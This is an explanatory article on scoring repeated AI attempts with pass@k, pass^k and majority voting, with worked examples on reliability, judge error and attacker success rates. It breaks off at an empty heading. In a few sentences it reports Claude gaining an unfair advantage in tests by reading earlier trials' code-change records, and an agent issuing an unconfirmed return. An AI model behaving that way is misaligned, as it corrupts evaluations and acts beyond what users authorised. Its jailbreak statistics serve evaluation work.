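# Choosing between pass@k, pass^k and majority voting for questions of capability, misuse and reliability

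## Repeated attempts and the scores built from them

Pass@k, pass^k and majority voting are ways of scoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system after running it several times on the same task. Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can succeed on one run and fail on the next when given the same request, so evaluators need a rule for combining the results into one number. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", requires all k runs to succeed. Majority voting requires the most common answer among the k runs to be right. The same set of runs can score 75% under one rule and 25% under another.

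### Why results vary from run to run

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

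Setting the temperature to zero often does not make a model's answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that an open model produced 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company's engineers traced the cause to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different sums, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. When the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no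 longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

Such small differences grow when the system is an agent, a model that uses tools in a loop and reacts to what they return. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. They tested three models, each with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. In one example, the agent was asked for a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke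 the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation in these experiments, and it could lower the share of problems solved. With the same surrounding software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems on average at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference.

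Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Tools respond at different speeds, and people phrase the same request in different ways. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer, so the wording changes from run to run while the underlying request stays fixed.

How much scores vary between runs depends on the task and the system. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate online business software, gives partial credit between 0 and 1. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, which looks much more like a fixed inability than bad luck.

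### Tasks, attempts, judges and checkers

A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. An *attempt* is one complete run of a system on one task, which ends in success or failure. Other sources use different terms, and "sample" can mean either an attempt or a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls an attempt a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and other writers call it a "rollout". Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use "sample" for an attempt and "instance" for a task. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a "sample" is a task and each repetition is an "epoch".

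The *system* under test includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them, often called a scaffold or harness. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-Bench-Verified problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore work on prompts, tools and settings before they measure anything, which is called *elicitation*.

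The *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A good judge checks what happened rather than what the agent reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the judge should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Judges sometimes fail good attempts and pass bad ones. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Yao and colleagues concede that in their own test, an agent could pass after issuing a return that the customer had never explicitly confirmed. Such errors affect every score in the next part.

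A *checker* is anything that can tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the time of use, when no evaluator is present. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how a checker differs from a judge. It describes a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into code. The system could test candidate programs on a few public tests, up to a fixed number of trials, before submitting one final program. The researchers then ran that program on the public tests and on additional hidden ones. The public tests were the checker and the full set was the judge, so a program could pass the checker and still fail the hidden tests.

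An *oracle* is a checker that is always right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use the word for a selector that knows the tests in advance. They contrast this with ordinary code completion, where the programmer has usually written no tests for the suggested code and wants to see one suggestion rather than a hundred.

The last basic term is the *per-task success rate*, written p, which is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. It can vary widely between tasks in the same test. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The rate depends on the system as well as the task, since a task that is hard for one system may be easy for another.

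An evaluator can't observe p directly, only how many attempts succeeded, so Milletarì and Kundu strictly distinguish the true probability from the observed pass rate. With five attempts, the two can differ widely. A system with p = 0.9 will succeed on all five about 59% of the time and look flawless, while one with p = 0.005 will fail all five about 98% of the time and look incapable.

### One table scored four ways

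The table below shows invented results for four arithmetic tasks, each attempted five times. It lists the answers themselves because majority voting depends on them. The four columns on the right show each task's contribution to each score, and the bottom row averages those contributions.

| Task | Correct answer | Answers in five attempts | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | maj@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
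| A | 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 42 | 42, 40, 42, 36, 48 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 9, 7, 9, 9, 7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 50, 55, 50, 50, 65 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **45%** | **75%** | **25%** | **50%** |

*pass@1* is the success rate on each task, averaged over all tasks in a test. Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the estimate is 45%. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many evaluators run each task only once and also call the result pass@1. An evaluator who made only the fourth attempt at each task would have reported 25%, while one who made only the first, second, third or fifth would have reported 50%.

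*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Tasks A, B and C each have at least one success in their row, so pass@k is 75%. *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed, also averaged over tasks. Only task A succeeds on every attempt, so pass^k is 25%.

The *attempt budget*, k, is the number of attempts that a user, an attacker or an evaluator can make, and neither score can be interpreted without it. Five results per task are enough to estimate the scores for smaller budgets too. Task B's five attempts form ten possible pairs, of which seven contain at least one success and one contains two. Task C has the same counts. Averaged across the tasks in the table, pass@2 is therefore 60% and pass^2 is 30%. Both scores are 45% at k = 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows.

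*maj@k*, also called self-consistency or cons@k, is the share of tasks on which the most common answer among k attempts is correct. The system was right in two of five attempts on both task B and task C. On task B the three wrong answers all differed, so the correct answer, 42, won with two votes. On task C the three wrong answers were the same and outvoted the correct one. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that pass@k depends only on whether a success occurs, while a vote also depends on how the errors split.

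Even "majority" has more than one meaning in software. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, which documents how Inspect combines repeated runs, lists the average as the default and pass@k, pass^k, "mode" and "majority" as alternatives. Mode takes the most common score, and majority requires more than half. If the judge has already marked each answer right or wrong, both options count the marks rather than the answers. Task B, with two answers marked right and three marked wrong, would then fail, and the 50% in the table would drop to 25%.

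Majority voting also needs answers that software can compare. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) restrict their method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. They add that it could extend to free text with a good measure of whether two texts agree. Two correct computer programs may not share a single line, so counting identical texts would not produce a winner.

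Pass@k grew out of program synthesis, the automatic writing of code. Kulal and colleagues reported a "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials. Chen and colleagues, who credit them with the idea, made pass@k standard with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over a model's sampled answers on arithmetic and common-sense reasoning tests. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer-service agents, which must handle the same request correctly again and again.

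### Four questions and two kinds of evaluator

People consult these scores to settle different questions, and four recur.

One question is whether a system can do something at all. A government asks this when it wants to know if a model can break into a protected computer network, and so does a researcher tracking progress in mathematics.

Pass@k also measures what a persistent user or attacker could obtain. They can repeat the same request until it works, they run out of time or money, or the provider stops them. Security researchers call pass@k in this setting *attack success rate at k* (ASR@k), the share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches at least once in k attempts.

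A company that wants an agent to issue refunds overnight needs to know instead whether the system can run unattended, since nobody will look at the result before it takes effect. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar point of tax law can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the question for that person is what answer a user gets when they can't check it.

Each of these questions is about a quantity in the world, such as the chance that an attacker with a hundred tries succeeds. Statisticians call the quantity that a score should estimate the *estimand*, and the choice of score helps determine it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science writes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the choice between pass@k, a majority and an average over attempts "affects what is being measured". The network, which links public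 bodies from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to pick the method that fits their aim and to document it. It distinguishes aims that concern typical performance from risk assessments that concern the worst case.

The people who run the tests fall roughly into two groups. Safety assessors, who work in government institutes, specialist outside organisations and AI developers, want to know whether a system could cause serious harm. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a typical result, the share of private capture-the-flag tasks (exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software) that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. The share was 55% for the newest model from each developer.

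Product evaluators want to know whether a system is good enough to sell, buy or keep in service. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests whether its editing agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, about draft guidance of January 2026, names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of such results.

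Both groups can work in the same organisation, as they do at large AI developers, and the same task can serve different questions over time. Anthropic describes product teams as starting with tasks that an agent mostly fails, to find out what it can do. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the team moves the tasks into a regression suite, a set of tests that it runs continuously to catch any decline, and expects a pass rate close to 100%.

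## What the mathematics says each score measures

All of these scores depend on the per-task success rate, p, and on how p varies across the tasks in a test. Majority voting also depends on which wrong answers the system gives.

### From one task to a whole test

Suppose a system succeeds on each attempt at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k.

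Under pass@k, a small chance of success on each attempt soon becomes a large chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 40% chance of succeeding 90 times in a row.

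Writing E[ ] for the average over all the tasks in a test, each with its own p, gives the two general formulas:

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, notes that pass^k equals pass^1 raised to the power k when attempts are independent. This is true of a single task. For a whole test, each task's pass^1 has to be raised to the power k before averaging, because Milletarì and Kundu warn that applying such a formula to the test's average generally gives a different quantity.

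Evaluators estimate both scores from n attempts at each task, c of which succeeded. Yao and colleagues give the formulas, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n:

pass@k ≈ average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The same counting of pairs gave seven and one out of ten for task B in the earlier table. Using the observed rate, c/n, in place of p overestimates pass^k on average, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, and the same reasoning shows that it underestimates pass@k. With p = 0.5 and five attempts, for example, it gives an average pass^2 of 30% instead of 25%. The counting formulas need at least k attempts per task, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer. Estimating scores for larger k requires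 an assumption about how p varies across tasks. Tironi and colleagues fitted a distribution of p to five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions. For budgets of up to 60 attempts, their estimates differed from 80-attempt reference values by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for estimates using c/n.

### Refusing is the mirror image of attacking

The two scores are closely related when one side's success is the other's failure. If an attacker reaches a harmful goal with probability a on each attempt, the model withstands that attempt with probability 1 − a. Counting each refusal as a success for the defender, the model's pass^k is E[(1 − a)^k]. The attacker's ASR@k is E[1 − (1 − a)^k]. Therefore:

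pass^k for refusing = 1 − ASR@k

If a model refuses each harmful request 99% of the time, its pass^90 for refusing is about 40%, and an attacker's ASR@90 is about 60%. A safety assessor who reports ASR@k is therefore also reporting how reliably the model refuses.

This relation holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because "the model refused every time" and "at least one attempt got through" are always opposites. But it holds only if every response counts as either a refusal or a successful attack, and never both. Some responses that Nguyen and colleagues examined only translated the harmful request back into English, which neither refuses it nor helps the attacker.

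### Why an average success rate does not settle the other scores

Two hypothetical systems both have a pass@1 of 50%. The "coin-flip" system has p = 0.5 on every task, while the "all-or-nothing" system has p = 1 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Coin-flip: pass@k | Coin-flip: pass^k | All-or-nothing: pass@k | All-or-nothing: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
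| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |

With eight attempts and a perfect checker, a user of the coin-flip system can solve almost any task in the test, but repeating the all-or-nothing system gains nothing. Without a checker, the all-or-nothing system is much more predictable, and anyone who knows which half of the tasks it can do can leave those tasks to it.

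These two systems are the extremes. Any system with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass@8 between 50% and 99.6%, and a pass^8 between 0.4% and 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the upper limit for pass@k and shows that the more p varies across tasks around a given average, the lower pass@k is. Extra attempts add nothing on tasks that the system always solves, and little on tasks that it almost never solves.

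For any one task, pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1, because 1 − (1 − p)^2 + p^2 = 2p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. So if two systems have the same average pass@1, the one with the higher average pass@2 must have an average pass^2 that is lower by the same amount. No such rule holds for larger k.

Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k and pass^k. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests agents on filling in auditors' working papers, with eight runs per task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had a pass@1 of 44%, but Astra had the higher pass@8 (76% against 64%) and Sol had the higher pass^8 (18% against 13%). Putting 44% into the single-task formulas would have predicted a pass@8 of 99% and a pass^8 of 0.1% for both. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same pass@1 (29%) and the same pass@8 (58%), but GLM-5.2 had a pass^8 of 16% and Kimi K3 had 0%.

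The average, pass@1, and another score can also change independently. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when they sent harmful requests to two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The chance of success per attempt fell for many requests, but for others it rose from almost zero to a small positive value, which made at least one success in 49 attempts appreciably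 more likely.

### Why pass@k often climbs slowly

Each extra attempt halves the coin-flip system's remaining failures. The formula (1 − p)^k predicts this kind of exponential decline for any single task, at a rate that depends on p. The average failure rate over a whole test often declines much more slowly, following a *power law*, in which it is roughly proportional to k^−b for some fixed b. Each doubling of the attempts, rather than each extra attempt, then cuts failures by a constant fraction.

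Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. They used records of Pythia language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse) on 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts, as expected, and the power law appeared only in the average across them. Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of failures once failures are rare.

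The cause is a small number of very hard tasks. Suppose a third of a test's tasks have p = 0.1, a third have 0.01 and a third have 0.001. On average, 75% of the tasks remain unsolved after 10 attempts, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. The system has almost certainly solved the easiest group by the hundredth attempt and the middle group by the thousandth, so nearly all remaining failures then come from the hardest group. Someone who first averaged the three success rates, to get 3.7%, would wrongly predict that only 2% of the tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts.

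If a system's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is exactly 1/(k + 1). Such a system also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 88.9%, between those of the coin-flip and all-or-nothing systems. Increasing the number of attempts from 99 to 199 halves its failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to k^−b. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies that the density has this form near zero. The even spread corresponds to b = 1. When b is smaller, more tasks have p near zero, and halving the failure rate eventually takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many at b = 0.5 and about ten times at b = 0.3.

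Not every test produces a power law. Jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the attempt budget. With no nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. If a system has no chance of solving 10% of a test's tasks (p = 0 for each), pass@k can approach 90% but never exceed it.

A smooth average curve is therefore a poor guide to any particular task. If an attacker has one goal, their chance of success follows the exponential curve for that goal, which may be close to 1 after ten attempts or still near zero after a thousand.

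### The same task k times, or k different tasks

Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, but a company whose agent handles k different requests in a day usually wants to know the chance that it gets all of them right. If the requests are independent random draws from the same pool as the test, the agent succeeds on each with probability E[p], which is pass@1, and gets all k right with probability (E[p])^k.

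Both imaginary systems have a 0.5^8, or 0.4%, chance of passing eight different tasks. The all-or-nothing system's pass^8 is 50%, or 128 times as high, because pass^8 repeats the same task and the system passes half of the tasks every time. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 69% and a pass^8 of 44%. Given eight audit tasks drawn at random, it should pass all of them only about 5% of the time.

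Pass^k is never lower than (pass@1)^k, and the two are equal only when every task has the same p. A forecast for a varied workload based on pass^k will therefore be too optimistic unless the tasks are equally hard. The success rate on a real workload can fall between the two values, because one day's requests may resemble each other.

ASR@k describes an attacker who makes k attempts at one harmful goal. An attacker who would accept any of several goals can instead try k different ones once each, and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − E[a])^k, which is at least as high as ASR@k. For example, suppose a model always complies with half of all harmful goals and never with the rest. Eight attempts at one randomly chosen goal then have a 50% chance of at least one success, while one attempt at each of eight randomly chosen goals has a 99.6% chance.

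### Where majority voting ends up

As the number of attempts grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the system gives that answer. With enough attempts, the system's most probable answer is therefore almost certain to win the vote, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a system answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Its other attempts could split among six wrong answers, each with probability 10%, or all give the same wrong answer, with probability 60%.

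| Attempts (k) | maj@k, six wrong answers at 10% | maj@k, one wrong answer at 60% | pass@k, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 35% | 78% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% | almost 100% |

The table assumes that ties are broken at random. Pass@k is the same in both cases, while voting turns the same 40% into near-certain success in one case and near-certain failure in the other. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote settles in fewer attempts when the gap between the two most probable answers is wider.

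As k grows, maj@k over a whole test approaches the share of tasks whose most probable answer is correct. A correct answer with p above 0.5 always wins the vote eventually, but a lower p can be enough if the errors are spread across many different answers. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting gave the correct answer on 45%.

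The accuracy of majority voting does not always move steadily towards its final value as the number of votes grows. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) describes five sets of questions with two possible answers, where a single attempt is right 75% of the time on each set. With more votes, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls on another, rises slowly on a third, dips and then recovers on a fourth, and rises and then falls on the fifth.

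A simpler example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. In this example, p is 0.8 on 60% of a test's questions and 0.3 on the other 40%, so one attempt is right 60% of the time. With five votes, accuracy rises to 63%, because voting gains more correct answers on the easier questions than it loses on the harder ones. With very many votes, accuracy returns to 60%, because the system gets all of the easier questions right and all of the harder ones wrong.

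A change that improves pass@k can make majority voting worse. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that more varied attempts help when only one has to be correct. Voting works better when attempts concentrate on the correct answer, and extra variety can spread them out enough that the correct answer no longer has the most votes.

### How a judge's mistakes build up

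The formulas so far assume that the judge marks every attempt correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the correction for a single attempt. If the judge passes a true success with probability t and a failure with probability f, the apparent success rate is tp + f(1 − p). On a task the system can never do, p is zero, so the apparent rate is f.

Each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success. If the judge does this with probability f and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. When f is 1%, a system that always fails appears to succeed 1% of the time after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after 100. A judge that seems accurate on single attempts can therefore make a harmless model look dangerous under pass@100.

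The problem is worst on tasks with very low p, where safety assessors have most reason to use large attempt budgets. If p is 0.001 and the judge has a 1% false-positive rate but never misses a real success, only about one in eleven of the attempts it passes is a real success. Checking the passed attempts by hand would reveal this.

A judge distorts pass^k mainly by failing correct attempts. If it wrongly fails 1% of a flawless system's attempts, the system's apparent pass^8 is 92% and its apparent pass^100 is 37%. Judging errors affect majority voting less if the judge marks only the winning answer, because the judge can then make only one mistake per task, regardless of the number of votes.

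Judges' mistakes may not be independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings of the same item by a language model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. A judge that sees different attempts at the same task might also make the same mistake on all of them. If a 1% false-positive rate came entirely from one task in a hundred where the judge accepts every wrong answer, the apparent pass@100 of an incapable system would be 1%, rather than the 63% that independent mistakes would give. A judge's average error rate is therefore not enough to correct pass@k.

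### When attempts are not independent

The single-task formulas for pass@k and pass^k also require the attempts to be independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, states that its pass^k scores require attempts that, for a fixed task and fixed system settings, are independent and have the same chance of success.

Differences in difficulty between tasks don't violate this condition. They mean that two attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, but averaging the formulas over p already accounts for that. Ignoring this tendency makes pass@1 look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 2.5 percentage points when they treated all 400 results as separate evidence about a wider population of tasks, and 7.3 when they allowed for having seen only 20 tasks.

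The condition fails when something other than the task links the attempts, such as a fault that lasts for a whole session. Suppose a tool is down in one session out of 20, so that every attempt in that session fails, and the agent succeeds on 94.7% of attempts in the other 19. Its overall success rate is 90%, and the formulas for independent attempts give a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. But if all eight attempts run in the same session, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds and a 62% chance that all eight do.

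At the same average success rate, linked attempts of this kind always give a lower pass@k and a higher pass^k than independent attempts. The reasoning is the same as for tasks of different difficulty, except that here p varies between sessions. In the extreme case, every attempt in a session gives the same answer, and pass@k, pass^k and maj@k all equal pass@1.

An evaluator who runs every attempt in one session can't detect variation between sessions. If the tool was working during that session, the counting formula would give an average pass^8 of about 65%, but a customer who returned on eight separate days would get eight successes only 43% of the time. Bay and Yearick found almost no such variation when a small model answered the same mathematics problems in five separate runs, but agents depend on tools and servers that may be less stable.

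Voting loses much of its benefit when attempts are correlated. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time in 70% of sessions, and 30% of the time in the rest. Its overall success rate is 65%, so a majority vote across many independent sessions would almost always be right. With many votes from a single session, accuracy approaches 70%, because the wrong answer wins in the other 30% of sessions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) models this effect with a formula based on the average success rate and the correlation between attempts.

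Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that raises the chance of success. Someone guessing among ten possible codes has a 10% chance on each guess. Ten independent random guesses succeed 65% of the time, but ten guesses that never repeat a code are certain to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula for independent attempts may not describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt. A calculation based on the single-attempt success rate can underestimate such an attacker's chance of success.

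## The argument for choosing the score by how the system is used

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Which of these an evaluator needs depends on what people do with the attempts. If a programmer asks for fifty versions of a function and has good tests, they can use the tests to find one that works, and failures among the other 49 do no harm. If fifty customers each ask for a refund, each gets only one attempt, so every failure affects a customer.

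### Four facts that settle the choice

The choice of score depends on who can recognise a success, whether one success or one failure decides the outcome, how many attempts someone can make, and what happens when an attempt fails.

A correct answer among fifty is useful only if someone or something can pick it out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes pass@k as the upper limit on a user's success rate with a real checker. The user reaches that limit only if the checker always finds a correct attempt when there is one, and the paper calls the shortfall the *generation-verification gap*. A user who has no checker and picks one of the k attempts at random succeeds with probability p, the same as with a single attempt.

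Whether one success or one failure decides the outcome depends on how results combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguished cases where a system's reliability depends on the total effort of several people, on the weakest link or on the best shot. Repeated attempts can combine in the same ways. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, pass@k is the highest result among k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the lowest result, averaged in the same way, and pass@1 is the mean.

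The number of attempts, k, should depend on how much money, time or access the user or attacker has. If an attempt costs $2 and an attacker has $100, k is 50. If the price halves, k is 100. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, this raises the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 92% to 99.4%. A customer waiting on the phone may have time for only one attempt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to reproduce the conditions of actual use as far as practical, and the attempt budget is one of those conditions.

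Pass@k also treats failures as free. At a 5% success rate, a system fails 19 times on average before it first succeeds. That hardly matters if each failure wastes a few seconds of computing, but it matters a great deal if each one corrupts a customer's account. For an attacker, a failure may end the campaign, because the provider closes the account or the target notices. Suppose each failure does this with probability d. The chance of success within k attempts is then:

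p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 5% and k = 50, the attacker succeeds 92% of the time if failures carry no risk, 80% if each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, and 34% if each has a 10% chance. If the first failure always ends it, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker's success rate therefore falls from pass@50 to pass@1 as failures become more likely to end the campaign.

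Some failures also change the task for later attempts. Anthropic advises evaluators to start every trial from a clean environment, partly because what one trial leaves behind can help the next as well as hinder it. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Outside a test, each attempt often starts from whatever state the last one left. An agent that has deleted a database can't try again on that database unless somebody kept a copy, so pass@k describes the agent's usefulness only where the user can undo its mistakes.

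### From situation to score

The table applies these four facts to seven common situations.

| Situation | Who can tell a good attempt from a bad one in time | What decides the outcome | Cost of a bad attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a reliable test suite | The tests | One success | Computing time | pass@k |
| Attacker who recognises success | The attacker | One success | Little or nothing | ASR@k |
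| Attacker with one irreversible try | Nobody | The only attempt | The whole plan | pass@1 |
| Customer-facing agent | Nobody | One failure | A lost customer | pass^k |
| High-volume service whose losses add up | Staff, afterwards | The total of all losses | A limited sum | Failure rate × volume × average loss |
| Question with no checker | Nobody | The one answer the user accepts | A wrong decision | pass@1, or maj@k if the system takes a vote |
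| Refusal that must always hold | The attacker | One failure to refuse | Serious harm | pass^k for refusing, which is 1 − ASR@k |

An attacker with one irreversible try at the real target may still be able to practise on a faithful copy. In that case, pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k practice attempts produces a plan that works on the copy. Whether the final attempt succeeds then depends on how often such a plan also works on the real target.

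For a customer-facing agent, k is the number of times the agent must handle the same request correctly. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k to address this need for consistency. For a customer who makes only one request, the chance of success is pass@1. The row also assumes that nobody reviews the agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents with more autonomy need to be more reliable. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

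Attempts can all agree on a wrong answer, which is a risk when users rely on agreement because nobody can check the answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patients' records, separates cases where every attempt gives the correct verdict, which pass^k measures, from cases where every attempt gives the same wrong one. If every case is of the second kind, the system is perfectly consistent but its pass^k is zero. A user who sees only that the answers agree can't tell whether they are right.

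The table leaves out the question of whether a model can do something at all, because that question isn't tied to a particular user. Pass@k with a large k is the natural score for it, as long as the judge is accurate, but a score of zero needs checking. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task on all 100 attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k describes only repeated attempts by the present model. It neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training, so an assessor worried about someone retraining the model needs other evidence.

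### One model, two correct verdicts

Suppose a safety assessor finds that a model breaks into a certain kind of server on 5% of attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A product team tests the same model on refund requests and finds that it mishandles 5% of them. The chance that it handles 50 in a row correctly is 0.95^50, or 8%.

The assessor reports that the model is capable enough to be dangerous, and the product team reports that it is too unreliable to handle refunds unsupervised. Both are right, because repetition makes a rare event likely. Even at a 5% success rate, the model will probably succeed at hacking at least once if it tries many times, and even at a 95% success rate, it will probably get at least one refund wrong if it handles many.

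The two verdicts can even concern the same skill. A security firm might use the model to test its clients' servers with their permission. If the firm runs the model once per client, it finds a way in for one vulnerable client in 20. If it runs the model 50 times per client overnight, with a program that confirms each entry, it succeeds for 92% of them. The model and the firm's commercial purpose are the same in both cases, but in the second the firm has a checker and can tolerate failed attempts.

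These figures assume that the 5% applies to every server and every refund request. If the system instead succeeds every time on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, 50 attempts at one randomly chosen server still have only a 5% chance of producing a success. This distinction is central to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the work of Rabanser and colleagues and argues that an operator can plan around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not around failures that change from run to run.

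### When losses add up

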